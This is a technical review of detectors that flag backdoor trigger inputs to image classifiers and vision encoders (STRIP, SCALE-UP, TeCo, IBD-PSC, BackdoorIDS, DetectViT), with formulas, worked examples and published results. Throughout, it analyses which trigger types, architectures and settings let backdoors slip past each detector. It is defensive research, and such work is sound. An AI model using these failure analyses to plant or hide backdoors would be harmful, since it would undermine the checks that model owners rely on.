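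SCALE-UP lost some of its advantage when Hou and colleagues repeated the comparison with another ResNet. They confirmed the high AUROC on CIFAR-10 for patches (0.962) and SSBA (0.942), but on WaNet they got 0.672, compared with Guo and colleagues' 0.918. A blended trigger, which Guo and colleagues had not included in their main comparison, gave 0.644. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the AUROC was 0.563 for WaNet and 0.531 for the blended trigger. The two groups trained their own backdoored models and used different sets of larger images, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, relying on SCALE-UP against a warp would be unwise without testing it on a similar model.

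### Triggers that lose to an overlay

Both detectors assume that the trigger dominates the rest of the image. In STRIP, the trigger has to override the content of a second picture, and in SCALE-UP it has to keep working when the whole picture is brightened. This difference may explain the results on WaNet and SSBA. STRIP's overlay mixes WaNet's warped picture with the unwarped edges of another, and it covers SSBA's faint noise with unrelated detail. SCALE-UP's multiplication leaves the shapes in place and makes faint differences larger until the pixels reach their maximum value.

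STRIP is less effective against triggers that work only on certain classes. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model to label pictures from seven classes as "horse" when they carried a patch. The patch worked 98.2% of the time on those classes, but only 19.7% on ships and 12.4% on trucks. STRIP's overlays can therefore add content on which the patch has little effect. The scores of clean pictures and trigger inputs still differed, but Gao and colleagues concluded that a defender without examples of the trigger would probably not detect the attack. When Guo and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, STRIP's AUROC was 0.617 on CIFAR-10 and 0.601 on Tiny ImageNet. SCALE-UP, which adds no content from other classes, scored 0.971 and 0.936.

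STRIP can perform even worse against sample-specific triggers. Liu and colleagues tested it against the Input-aware attack, whose models learn to ignore a pattern made for another image. They used five datasets with two networks each and 100 clean overlays per image. STRIP's AUROC was between 0.25 and 0.43 in nine of the ten settings.

An AUROC of 0.25 means that a random trigger input has lower entropy than a random clean picture only a quarter of the time. The model was typically less certain about the copies of trigger inputs than about the copies of clean pictures. Because STRIP flags low entropy, at many thresholds it would flag a larger share of the clean pictures than of the trigger inputs.

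The likely reason is that the overlay breaks the match between pattern and image. The model then ignores the pattern, as it was trained to, and has to classify a mixture of two pictures with added clutter. Its prediction would therefore be less certain than for an overlay on a clean picture.

Flipping the rule to flag high entropy would turn an AUROC of 0.25 into 0.75. But the defender would have to know the attack was of this type, and the flipped detector would miss patch triggers. Flagging both unusually low and unusually high entropy would catch some attacks of each type and roughly double the false alarms.

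STRIP's AUROC was 0.944 in the tenth setting, a Swin Transformer on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. A Swin Transformer is a vision transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with other random seeds and concluded that the choice of network influences STRIP's performance. Attack strength doesn't explain the exception, because the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time on the Swin Transformer and more than 99% of the time on both Tiny ImageNet models, where STRIP's AUROC was 0.43 and 0.42.

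Hou and colleagues found a second exception when STRIP reached 0.962 against the Input-aware attack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Liu and colleagues got 0.283 on the same dataset with a closely related network. The gap probably comes from how each group trained the backdoor, for instance how strongly the model learned to reject mismatched patterns, but neither paper establishes the cause. On the ImageNet subset, Hou and colleagues measured 0.528, close to chance.

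STRIP's results were also uneven on SSBA, where the hidden noise again differs from image to image. They ranged from 0.364 to 0.808 across Liu and colleagues' ten settings. STRIP may therefore detect a sample-specific trigger on one model but rank images with such a trigger as safer than clean ones on another. The defender can't tell which will happen from clean images alone, because their scores look ordinary in both cases.

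SCALE-UP avoids the overlay but can still fail. Hou and colleagues measured its AUROC against the Input-aware attack as 0.967 on CIFAR-10 but 0.322 on the ImageNet subset.

### What clipping does to bright and dark pixels

SCALE-UP multiplies an image's colour values, but an ordinary 8-bit image can only hold values from 0 to 255, so any larger result becomes 255. This happens to every value of 85 or more at factor 3, and to every value above 23 at factor 11. Most of a normally lit photograph then turns white or a few pure colours, and only the darkest areas keep any shading.

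Hou and colleagues point out that this can cause both false alarms and missed triggers. Black pixels stay at 0 and white pixels stay at 255 whatever the factor, so a clean image made up largely of black and white hardly changes, keeps its label and looks like a trigger input. SCALE-UP misses a trigger when a white square disappears into its whitened surroundings and the label changes, making the input look clean. A black square would stay visible, so whether SCALE-UP catches a trigger can depend on the trigger's colour.

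In their measurements across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP wrongly flagged 19% to 29% of clean pictures from classes other than the target and 54% to 94% of those from the target class. With the patch trigger, the two rates were 29% and 73%, or about a third of all clean pictures if the ten classes are equally common. The AUROC for that attack was 0.962, so SCALE-UP ranked the pictures well but raised far too many false alarms at the threshold in use.

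Clipping can't be the whole explanation, because it affects all classes alike and the target class did much worse. Perhaps a backdoored model tends to return the target label for heavily distorted images in general, so clean pictures of the target class would keep their label. Hou and colleagues respond to the clipping problem by scaling the model's weights, which have no upper limit.

The data-limited version of SCALE-UP should reduce these false alarms, since it lowers the scores of classes whose predictions rarely change under brightening. But it chooses the correction by predicted label, so in a single-target attack every successful trigger input gets the same correction as clean pictures of the target class. If those pictures already score close to 1, a trigger input that scores 1 barely stands out from them after the correction.

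## Comparing stability across types of corruption: TeCo

STRIP and SCALE-UP each use one kind of alteration. TeCo applies 15 types of corruption and flags an image if its predicted label is stable under some of them but not others.

TeCo grew out of an experiment in which Liu and colleagues trained models with five backdoor attacks and tested them on sets of images under 15 standard corruptions, each at five severities. For each of the 75 combinations, they computed the accuracy on clean images and the attack success rate on trigger images. As severity rose, accuracy fell at about the same pace under most corruption types, but the change in attack success varied by type. For example, a model with the Input-aware backdoor kept returning the target label under some corruption types but easily lost it under others.

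Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier paper found that some image transformations disable a backdoor while others do not. Its defence used a single transformation, so the defender had to pick one that happened to break the trigger. TeCo removes the need for this choice because it uses the difference between transformations as the evidence.

### How TeCo scores a picture

To score a single unlabelled picture, Liu and colleagues look for changes of label instead, since a model that loses accuracy under a corruption must be changing its labels. The procedure has five steps:

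1. Run the model on the incoming picture and note the label.
2. Apply the first corruption type at severity 1 and run the model again. If the label has changed, record 1. If not, try severity 2, and so on up to 5, recording the first severity that changes the label.
3. Record 6 if the label survives all five severities.
4. Do the same for the other 14 corruption types.
5. Compute the standard deviation of the 15 numbers and flag the picture if it is above the threshold.

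If the recorded numbers are L₁ to L₁₅ and their mean is m, the score is

TeCo(x) = √( ((L₁ − m)² + (L₂ − m)² + … + (L₁₅ − m)²) / 15 )

Liu and colleagues don't specify whether to divide by 15 or 14, and both conventions are common. Dividing by 14 makes every score 3.5% larger. This doesn't change the pictures' ranking or the AUROC, but a threshold chosen under one convention will be slightly off under the other. Dividing by 15 gives scores from 0 to 2.49. The maximum occurs when about half the corruption types change the label at severity 1 and the rest never change it.

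For each corruption, TeCo records only the first severity at which the label changes. If fog changes the label at severity 2, TeCo records 2 and stops testing fog, even if the original label would have come back at severity 3. Some corruptions, including all three kinds of noise, are random, so the same image can get a slightly different score each time, and an image close to the threshold might pass on one attempt and fail on the next.

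Liu and colleagues released their code in the CGCL-codes repository. It uses the imagecorruptions package to make the altered copies and runs inside BackdoorBench, an open benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences. BackdoorBench now has its own TeCo module, *detection_infer.teco*, with settings for the corruption type and maximum severity. The module records the detection rate and the false alarm rate at a series of thresholds.

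### A worked example

The table gives invented results for a clean image and a trigger image. Each number is the first severity that changed the label, listed in the same order as the corruption types.

| Corruption types | Clean picture | Trigger input |
|---|---|---|
| Noise: Gaussian, shot, impulse | 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | 3, 2, 3, 3 | 6, 1, 6, 6 |
| Weather: snow, frost, fog, brightness | 3, 3, 3, 4 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
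| Digital: contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | 3, 4, 4, 4 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |

The clean picture has one 2, ten 3s and four 4s, with a mean of 3.2. The squared distances from the mean add up to 4.4, and dividing by 15 and taking the square root gives a score of 0.54. The trigger picture has four 1s and eleven 6s, with a mean of 4.67. Its squared distances add up to 73.3, which gives a score of 2.21. Any threshold between the two scores would separate the two pictures.

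TeCo ran the model 49 times on the clean picture, once for the original and 48 times for corrupted copies. The trigger input took 60 runs. Each value of 1 required one run, and each value of 6 required five.

The numbers for the trigger input are extreme because the model's prediction depends on the trigger rather than the object. When a corruption breaks the trigger, the model goes back to classifying the object, so the label changes while the picture is still easy to recognise. When the trigger survives, the model returns the target label even if the object has almost disappeared. The clean picture loses its label more gradually, as the object becomes harder to see.

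A trigger on a picture that already belongs to the target class does no harm and leaves no such trace, since the label stays the same when corruption breaks the trigger. Liu and colleagues seem to leave these pictures out of their test sets. For CIFAR-10 they list 10,000 clean images and 9,000 trigger inputs, which is the number left after removing one of the ten classes.

Clean pictures can get high scores too. For example, a dim photograph's predicted label might change at severity 1 under fog and reduced contrast, and at severity 4 under the other 13 types. Its score would be 1.02, almost twice that of the clean picture in the table.

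### Triggers that respond evenly

If a trigger survives every corruption at every severity, TeCo records a 6 for all fifteen corruption types and gives the picture a score of 0, the lowest possible, after running the model the maximum 76 times. The picture then looks safer than the clean one, which scored 0.54, although STRIP's logic would flag it.

A trigger that every corruption breaks at severity 1 also scores 0, because all fifteen numbers are 1. The standard deviation measures only how far apart the numbers are, not how high they are. The mean would distinguish these cases, since it is 6 for the trigger that always survives, 1 for the one that always breaks and 3.2 for the clean picture. A defender could compute it from the same 15 numbers without running the model again, then inspect pictures with an unusual mean. Liu and colleagues didn't test such a rule. It would need some clean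 images to show which means are normal, and a sharp photograph of an easy object might also survive every corruption and cause a false alarm.

*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for speech models that looks for both extremes. It treats a label as suspicious if the label survives alterations that damage the speech content or changes under alterations that preserve it. The detector compares the pattern of label changes under each type of alteration with that of clean recordings, then combines the two results into one score. Its average AUROC over seven audio attacks was 0.979. Speech triggers differ from image triggers, so this figure doesn't apply to images, but the design shows that a defender can check for both kinds of anomaly using only hard labels.

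TeCo assumes that the trigger responds unevenly to different types of corruption. Wang and colleagues list it among the methods that make no assumption about the type of trigger, which is fair if "type" refers only to the trigger's appearance.

An attacker might get a trigger that is about equally robust to every type of corruption by training the model on corrupted images. Liu and colleagues tested a mild version of this by adding corrupted copies of the training images in three attacks on a traffic-sign model. TeCo's average AUROC was 0.902, compared with 0.926 for the same attacks and network without the added copies. The drop is small, but the copies weren't designed to make the trigger survive each type of corruption equally well, so the test is weak evidence about an attacker who aims for that.

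TeCo could also struggle with triggers that are real objects. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) examined objects such as earrings in photographs of faces. For some objects, attack success stayed high under several kinds of image damage that visibly lowered the model's accuracy, while for others, success and accuracy fell together as image quality declined. Either result could be a problem for TeCo, because the first kind of trigger may survive every corruption and the second may respond much as a clean picture does. However, the paper measured rates over many images, and a TeCo score depends on how the results for one image spread across 15 corruption types, so TeCo would have to be run on photographs of physical triggers to find out whether it detects them.

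### Results on seven attacks

For the main experiments, Liu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images with each of seven attacks: the BadNets patch, the blended trigger, the low-frequency trigger, Input-aware, WaNet, SSBA and LIRA, which learns an invisible sample-specific trigger. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB, Tiny ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. For each attack and dataset, they trained two networks, one convolutional and one based on a vision transformer. They left out the low-frequency attack on the ImageNet subset because it took too much computation, so there were 68 backdoored models in total.

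Liu and colleagues compared TeCo with STRIP and with a frequency detector from *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*. The frequency detector is a separate network that checks an image's frequency content for signs of tampering, without running the classifier. They trained it on all the clean training images of each dataset, with random blocks, noise, shadows and blends standing in for unknown triggers, whereas TeCo was given no clean images.

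TeCo's average AUROC was 0.943, against 0.852 for the frequency detector and 0.692 for STRIP. The next table shows the results for each attack, averaged over the datasets and networks.

| Attack | TeCo | Frequency detector | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Blended | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Low-frequency | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Input-aware | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| WaNet | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
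| LIRA | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| SSBA | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

The frequency detector did better than TeCo on blended and Input-aware triggers, and STRIP was slightly ahead on low-frequency ones. But both were useless against some attacks, while TeCo's lowest average AUROC for any attack was 0.91. The standard deviation of AUROC across attacks, averaged over the ten combinations of dataset and network, was 0.036 for TeCo, 0.183 for the frequency detector and 0.199 for STRIP. An owner who doesn't know what the trigger looks like should care more about this consistency than about which detector is best on a particular attack.

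If anything, the comparison favored the frequency detector. Its inventors also designed the low-frequency attack to evade it, and in its original form, which gives a yes or no answer, the detector caught only 54% of low-frequency trigger inputs on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues instead used its output as a score with an adjustable threshold, and it reached an AUROC of 0.886 with one network and 0.834 with the other.

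All of these figures come from TeCo's developers, who tested it against strong backdoors. They poisoned 10% of the training images, which is a high rate, and most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues report no tests at lower poisoning rates, so it's unclear whether the response to corruption is as uneven when the model has seen only a few dozen poisoned images.

The TeCo experiments did vary other parts of the attack. On GTSRB, the lowest AUROC was 0.874 across 30 models, which covered the blended, WaNet and SSBA attacks with ten target labels each. On a Swin Transformer, a small patch was no harder to detect than a larger one, with an AUROC of 0.996 for a patch covering 0.1% of the image and 0.978 for one covering 0.88%. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.890 for Sleeper Agent, an attack whose poisoned training images don't show the trigger.

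### The importance of noise

Liu and colleagues also ran TeCo with only some of the corruption types, averaging over the attacks, datasets and networks.

| Corruption types | Number of types | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 3 | 0.780 |
| Blur only | 4 | 0.661 |
| Weather only | 4 | 0.637 |
| Digital only | 4 | 0.536 |
| Noise and blur | 7 | 0.906 |
| Noise and weather | 7 | 0.907 |
| Noise and digital | 7 | 0.900 |
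| All except noise | 12 | 0.771 |
| All except blur | 11 | 0.935 |
| All except weather | 11 | 0.923 |
| All except digital | 11 | 0.938 |
| All | 15 | 0.945 |

The TeCo paper concludes that the method needs a diverse set of corruptions. Its results support a more specific conclusion, that TeCo needs noise and at least one other group of corruptions to compare it with. The twelve types other than noise did slightly worse than the three noise types alone, but adding any other group to noise raised the AUROC to at least 0.90. Removing blur, weather or digital corruptions from the full set lowered the AUROC by at most 0.022.

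One possible reason is that noise changes each pixel separately, while most of the other corruptions change neighbouring pixels together. The two might affect a faint or finely detailed trigger very differently. The ablation can't confirm this because it doesn't show whether the triggers survived noise better or worse than the other corruptions.

A defender can also save computation by using only some groups of corruptions. With just noise and blur, the maximum number of extra runs falls from 75 to 35 and the average AUROC drops by 0.039. Performance also becomes less consistent, as the standard deviation across attacks rises from 0.035 to 0.082. Dropping only the digital group is safer, with at most 55 extra runs, an average AUROC of 0.938 and a standard deviation of 0.042.

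### Other measures of spread

The standard deviation isn't the only way to measure how far apart 15 numbers are. Liu and colleagues tried four alternatives:

| Measure | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean deviation (average distance from the mean) | 0.945 |
| Standard deviation | 0.944 |
| Range (highest minus lowest) | 0.912 |
| Coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) | 0.895 |
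| Quartile deviation (from the middle half of the numbers) | 0.708 |

The mean deviation and the standard deviation are equally good. The weaknesses of the others are easy to see with small examples.

The range depends on only two of the 15 numbers, the largest and the smallest. A clean picture might lose its label at severity 1 under fog, never under a change of brightness, and at severity 3 under every other corruption. Its range would be 5, the same as that of the trigger input in the worked example, but its standard deviation would be much lower, at 0.93 compared with 2.21.

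Dividing the standard deviation by the mean makes fragile pictures look suspicious. A blurry clean picture with eight 1s and seven 2s has a standard deviation of 0.50, but its mean is low, so its coefficient of variation is 0.34. A trigger picture that only one corruption breaks, with one 1 and fourteen 6s, has a standard deviation of 1.25 and a coefficient of 0.22. The clean picture therefore looks more suspicious than the trigger picture when the two are ranked by coefficient.

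The quartile deviation leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the numbers, which is often sensible with messy data, but here the outliers are the evidence of a trigger. If a trigger breaks at severity 1 under the three noise types but survives the other 12 types, the middle half of the numbers are all 6s, so the quartile deviation is 0, while the standard deviation is 2.0.

### Lowering the maximum severity

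Stopping at a lower severity saves model runs but makes the score coarser. With a maximum of 1, each corruption type gives either 1 (the label changed) or 2 (it didn't), so the standard deviation depends only on how the 15 types divide between the two, and only eight scores are possible. A clean image whose label changes under three types gets the same score as a trigger image whose label changes under twelve.

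In the worked example, the version that needs less computation still separates the two images. At a maximum severity of 1, the clean image never changes its label and scores 0, while the trigger image has four 1s and eleven 2s and scores 0.44. Reducing computation this way is riskier with some models. For MobileViT on Tiny ImageNet, the AUROC averaged 0.954 over the five maximum severities, with a standard deviation of 0.050. At least one setting must therefore have scored about 0.90, compared with 0.974 when TeCo used all five severities. It was probably the lowest setting, since Liu and colleagues found that performance improves as the maximum rises.

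### Why a trigger should respond unevenly

Liu and colleagues trace the uneven response to the way attackers usually train a backdoor. The training minimises the sum of two errors:

J = Σ CE(C(x), y) + Σ CE(C(x̂), y_t)

The first sum runs over clean images x with their true labels y, and the second over trigger inputs x̂ with the target label y_t. C is the model's output, and CE is cross-entropy, an error that shrinks as the model puts more probability on the desired label. They suggest that training on these two goals teaches the model a shortcut, which is to react to the trigger and ignore the rest of the image.

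The TeCo paper suggests that a trigger has to be simple and repetitive for the model to learn it, so it offers the model few clues. Some corruptions damage texture and others damage structure, and the trigger may depend entirely on one of these. A photograph of a dog contains many clues of both kinds, so no single type of corruption makes it much harder to recognize than the others do.

Liu and colleagues looked for this effect while training three attacks on CIFAR-10. They corrupted clean images and the same images with the trigger, then measured how much the model's output changed in each case. The difference between the two changes grew as the training error fell. When they trained the attacks to keep this difference small, both TeCo and the attacks became less effective.

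The growing difference is weak evidence for the explanation. An untrained network's output barely depends on the image, so the difference starts small whatever the network later learns. The difference also grows whenever trigger inputs respond differently from clean images, even if a trigger survives every corruption equally well and its TeCo score is 0. An informative test would have tracked how unevenly each trigger input responded across the 15 corruption types.

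Other results don't fully fit the explanation. WaNet's warp is not a simple, repetitive pattern, yet TeCo detects it about as well as the blended trigger. If clean pictures respond evenly because of their rich content, they should also do so in a model without a backdoor. But when Liu and colleagues applied thresholds from a backdoored traffic-sign model to a clean one, TeCo flagged about 55% of clean pictures. This test covered only one combination of network and dataset, and the thresholds may have been wrong for the clean model. The result could also mean that backdoor training changes how a model handles clean pictures.

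Guan, Liang and He (2024) report in *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing* that TeCo can't separate trigger inputs from clean ones on some architectures, such as VGG. The attacks train these networks on the same two goals, so training on two goals is at most part of the cause. Liu and colleagues present the effect as an empirical finding and leave a formal theory to future work.

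### Varying the strength of one alteration

*NCCR* (Pu, Song and Wang, 2025) studies how trigger inputs respond to one kind of corruption, random noise, at different strengths. It uses the neuron coverage change rate, which measures how much the outputs of a network's neurons change when the defender adds noise to the image. This measure requires access to the model's internals, and it can detect a change even when the predicted label stays the same.

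Their introduction claims that trigger inputs are much less robust than clean ones, because the classification depends mostly on the trigger and disturbing it changes the output. Their own experiment with a patch trigger gave mixed results. They trained a VGG11 network to respond to a white 5-by-5 square and compared 1,000 clean images with the same images carrying the square. Under weak noise (strength 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255), the neuron outputs changed slightly less for the trigger inputs than for the clean images. The outputs for the trigger inputs changed more only at strength 256, which makes the picture unrecognisable.

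Pu and colleagues account for this by distinguishing bold triggers from faint ones. A model is so confident when it sees a bold patch that weak noise hardly affects its prediction, but noise easily disrupts a faint blended trigger. They therefore use noise strong enough to destroy any trigger.

At that strength, the noisy copy retains almost nothing of the original picture, so the network responds to it in much the same way whatever the picture was. The score then depends mainly on how far the original picture's neuron outputs were from the response to pure noise, and it no longer tests robustness in the usual sense. A trigger that activates some neurons strongly would produce a large distance, which may be a useful sign of a backdoor but doesn't show that trigger inputs are fragile.

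The experiment helps explain why TeCo measures spread. A detector that flags unusual stability under weak noise might catch the bold patch but miss the faint blend, and one that flags unusual fragility would do the reverse. TeCo can catch both if the trigger responds differently to other corruptions. For example, values of 1 for the three noise corruptions and 6 for the other twelve give a score of 2.0, while values of 6 for noise and 3 for the others give 1.2.

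Pu and colleagues report F1 scores of at least 0.998 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB for four attacks: the BadNets patch, the blended trigger, a striped pattern and a fake reflection. STRIP's F1 was 0.98 to 0.99 on the patch but only 0.63 to 0.74 on the other three. The evaluation did not include a warp or a sample-specific trigger. Their method sorts a collection of images into two clusters, so it needs enough trigger inputs to form a cluster and can't judge the first suspicious image that arrives. The paper lists presenting the results in more detail and reporting the running time as remaining work, so its near-perfect scores are best treated as provisional.

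## Checks that use weights, internal features or object detections

SCALE-UP and TeCo use only predicted labels. Confidence scores, weights and internal values give a defender more information, but each method that uses them adds an assumption about how triggers act inside the model.

### Amplifying the model instead of the picture

IBD-PSC avoids SCALE-UP's clipping problem by amplifying the model's batch-normalisation layers instead of the picture. Such a layer takes a value a, subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ and applies two learned numbers, γ and β:

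b = γ · (a − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Hou and colleagues multiply γ and β by 1.5, which makes the layer's output 1.5 times as large for the same input. They make n copies of the model (five by default). The first copy has the last k of these layers amplified, the second has the last k + 1, and so on.

If F_j(x) is the confidence that the copy with j amplified layers has in the original model's label for picture x, the score is

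PSC(x) = (F_k(x) + F_(k+1)(x) + … + F_(k+n−1)(x)) / n

PSC stands for "parameter-oriented scaling consistency". IBD-PSC flags the picture if the score is above 0.9. The paper's printed formula starts the sum at copy 1 instead of copy k, which is inconsistent with both the surrounding text and the division by n.

Suppose the five copies give a picture's original label confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95. The score is 0.97, so IBD-PSC flags the picture. If the confidences are 0.85, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, the score is 0.43 and the picture passes.

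To choose k, the defender amplifies the last layer, then one more layer at a time, until the model's error rate on a small set of clean images (100 in the paper) exceeds 60%. The published rule needs the true labels of these images. An owner without labels could probably count disagreements with the original model's predictions instead, since an accurate model classifies most of the images correctly.

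Amplifying too many layers can ruin the method. When Hou and colleagues amplified every batch-normalisation layer, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.664 for a blended trigger and to 0.224 for an attack whose poisoned training images keep their correct labels.

With the adaptive choice of k, the AUROC was between 0.967 and 1.000 for seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and slightly lower on traffic signs. The attacks included WaNet, the Input-aware attack, SSBA and a trigger that rotates the whole image by 16 degrees. Detection doesn't seem to need heavy poisoning, since the AUROC for three attacks on CIFAR-10 stayed above 0.98 as the poisoned share of the training data fell from 10% to 2%.

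Hou and colleagues also tested a version of IBD-PSC that ignores confidence scores and checks only whether the predicted label stays the same. Against a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, this version flagged 9.8% of clean pictures from classes other than the target, while the full method flagged 1.9%. Using confidence scores helped less against WaNet, where the rate fell from 10.1% to 8.2%. The full method also flagged 69% of clean pictures from WaNet's target class, which brings its rate across all clean pictures to about 14% if the ten classes are equally common.

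IBD-PSC also relies on predictions for trigger images being unusually stable, but it tests this by amplifying the later layers in copies of the model instead of corrupting the image. It also assumes that this amplification changes the predictions for clean images before it affects those for trigger images. The defender needs the model file to make the copies.

### The theory behind IBD-PSC

Hou and colleagues offer a proof that amplification should leave only the target label. It treats the values inside a layer as a point in space and has four steps:

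1. Assume that the points for each class form a Gaussian cloud, which is dense in the middle and thins out evenly.
2. A small trigger has to move pictures from every class into the region that the model assigns to the target class. The proof concludes that the target class must have the widest cloud.
3. Far away from all the clouds, the widest one has the highest density, so the model assigns distant points to the target class.
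4. Amplification moves every picture's point far out, so with enough of it the model returns the target label for everything.

A clean picture from another class then loses its label, while a trigger input already has the target label and keeps it.

The argument covers a single target class, so it doesn't apply to all-to-all attacks. It also requires the trigger's size to be much less than 1, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing one colour pixel from black to white gives a size of 1.73, so an ordinary patch can violate this requirement.

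Some of the paper's own measurements contradict the theorem, which predicts that amplifying any one layer strongly enough will make the model assign clean images to the target class. In a model with a patch backdoor, multiplying one layer's parameters by 100,000 caused only 29% of clean images to be assigned to that class. In a model attacked with a patch designed to evade defences, amplifying the first layer by the same factor produced a rate of 0.4%. Both rates were almost the same at a factor of 1,000, so further amplification is unlikely to raise them. Other layers and attacks did reach 100%.

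The theorem also implies that clean pictures from the target class should keep their label and cause false alarms. This happened with WaNet, but with the patch trigger the false alarm rate for that class was only 0.2%. Hou and colleagues say they did not expect these pictures to move to other classes, and they leave the question for future work. The test results therefore support IBD-PSC more than the proof does.

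### Clustering the embeddings of one masked picture

Many users download an encoder, a network that turns a picture into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers representing its content. They then train their own classifier on the embeddings or connect the encoder to a language model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, check a picture given to such an encoder by covering more and more of it:

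1. Divide the picture into a 16-by-16 grid and mask the 256 squares one at a time in random order, keeping a copy after each.
2. Run the encoder on the first three quarters of the sequence, about 190 copies.
3. Compute the average cosine distance D between the first five embeddings. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 0 when they point in the same direction.
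4. Multiply D by a factor s to get a radius.
5. Group all the embeddings with DBSCAN, a standard algorithm that links points in dense regions if they lie within the radius of each other. Flag the picture if this gives more than one group.

According to Huang and colleagues, an active trigger takes up nearly all of the encoder's attention, so masking other parts of the picture barely changes the embedding. The first five embeddings are almost identical, which makes the radius tiny. When the mask covers enough of the trigger to disable it, the encoder responds to the rest of the picture again. The embedding then jumps further than the radius, and DBSCAN starts a second group. A clean picture's embedding changes gradually from the start, which gives a larger radius.

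As an invented example, suppose s is 5 and D is 0.001 for a trigger input. The radius is then 0.005, so a jump of 0.2 splits the sequence. For a clean image with a D of 0.01, the radius is 0.05. If neighbouring embeddings are 0.02 apart, DBSCAN links them all in one chain, even though the last may be far from the first.

BackdoorIDS doesn't need class labels, because it only compares embeddings of the same image. The only labels it uses are the group numbers that DBSCAN assigns. It can therefore check an encoder that has no classifier, or one inside a captioning system such as LLaVA-1.5.

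The tests used patch triggers on four models and a faint image-wide trigger on LLaVA-1.5.

| Attack | Encoder | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 95.8% | 17.4% |
| Drupe | ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 19.2% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP with ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP with a vision transformer | 95.8% | 25.8% |
| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5 | 97.0% | 23.8% |

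BackdoorIDS's low detection rate for Drupe is less worrying than it looks, because only 49% of the trigger inputs it missed activated the backdoor, compared with 90% of those it caught.

False alarms are a bigger problem. In the BadCLIP test with a vision transformer, 2,500 of the 50,000 pictures carried a trigger. At the reported rates, BackdoorIDS flagged about 2,400 of them and 12,200 clean pictures, so about five out of six flags were wrong. A coarser 8-by-8 grid lowered the false alarm rate to 6.7% and the detection rate to 86.4%, which many owners would prefer. The decision rule may also contribute to the false alarms. Standard DBSCAN software gives a separate label to stray points that belong to no group, so under the published rule a single stray embedding is enough to flag a picture.

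Huang and colleagues call the method "zero-shot" because it needs no training and no clean images. It does need a value for the factor s. They used 5 for the two ResNets trained from scratch and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA-1.5. Large pretrained encoders need a larger s because they give nearly identical images very similar embeddings. They report that a wide range of values works, but someone using a different kind of encoder would still want clean images to check the choice.

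Like TeCo (Liu et al.), BackdoorIDS corrupts the image more at each step and looks for the point where the model's response changes. Unlike TeCo, it uses one kind of corruption instead of 15 and assumes that the trigger stops working abruptly during the sequence. When squares are covered in random order, a trigger that fits inside one square would stay uncovered in a quarter of the orders, so there would be no abrupt change to detect. The method also requires the backdoor to change the embedding, so it cannot detect attacks on the classification layers that follow the encoder.

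### Comparing attention heads in a single run

DetectViT, from the same group, compares a vision transformer's attention heads without altering the image. In each layer, every head has its own weights for how much the CLS token attends to each image patch. Huang and colleagues rescale each head's weights to sum to 1 and compute two scores.

The consistency score measures how far the heads attend to the same places. If a(l,h) is the list of weights for head h in layer l, then

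S_cons = max over layers l of [ average over pairs of heads g, h of cos(a(l,g), a(l,h)) ]

The cosine is 1 when two heads distribute their attention identically and 0 when they attend to entirely different patches.

The entropy variance score measures how much the heads differ in focus. The entropy of one head is

E(l,h) = −Σ a_i(l,h) · log a_i(l,h)

where i runs over the patches. As with STRIP's entropy over classes, a low value means that a few items have most of the weight. The score is

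S_var = max over layers l of [ variance of E(l,h) over the heads h ]

DetectViT flags the picture if either score is above its own threshold, which the defender sets with clean images.

The table shows an invented example with one layer, two heads and four patches, using natural logarithms.

| Picture | Head 1 | Head 2 | S_cons | S_var |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.31 | 0 |
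| Patch trigger | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Faint image-wide trigger | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

On the clean picture, the heads attend to different patches but are equally focused. A conspicuous patch trigger draws the heads to the same spot, which raises the consistency score, but they remain equally focused, so the variance of their entropies stays at 0. A faint trigger over the whole image has no single spot for the heads to attend to. Some heads spread their attention over nearly all the patches and others attend to the few where the pattern is strongest, so their entropies differ.

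Huang and colleagues tested each score separately on four attacks.

| Attack | Trigger | Detected by S_cons alone | Detected by S_var alone | Detected by either | False alarms with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | Patch | 100% | 80.4% | 100% | 1.6% |
| TrojViT | Several patches | 90.4% | 44.2% | 90.8% | 5.9% |
| BadCLIP | Patch | 100% | 89.5% | 100% | 0.2% |
| BadVision | Faint, image-wide | 0% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 3.0% |

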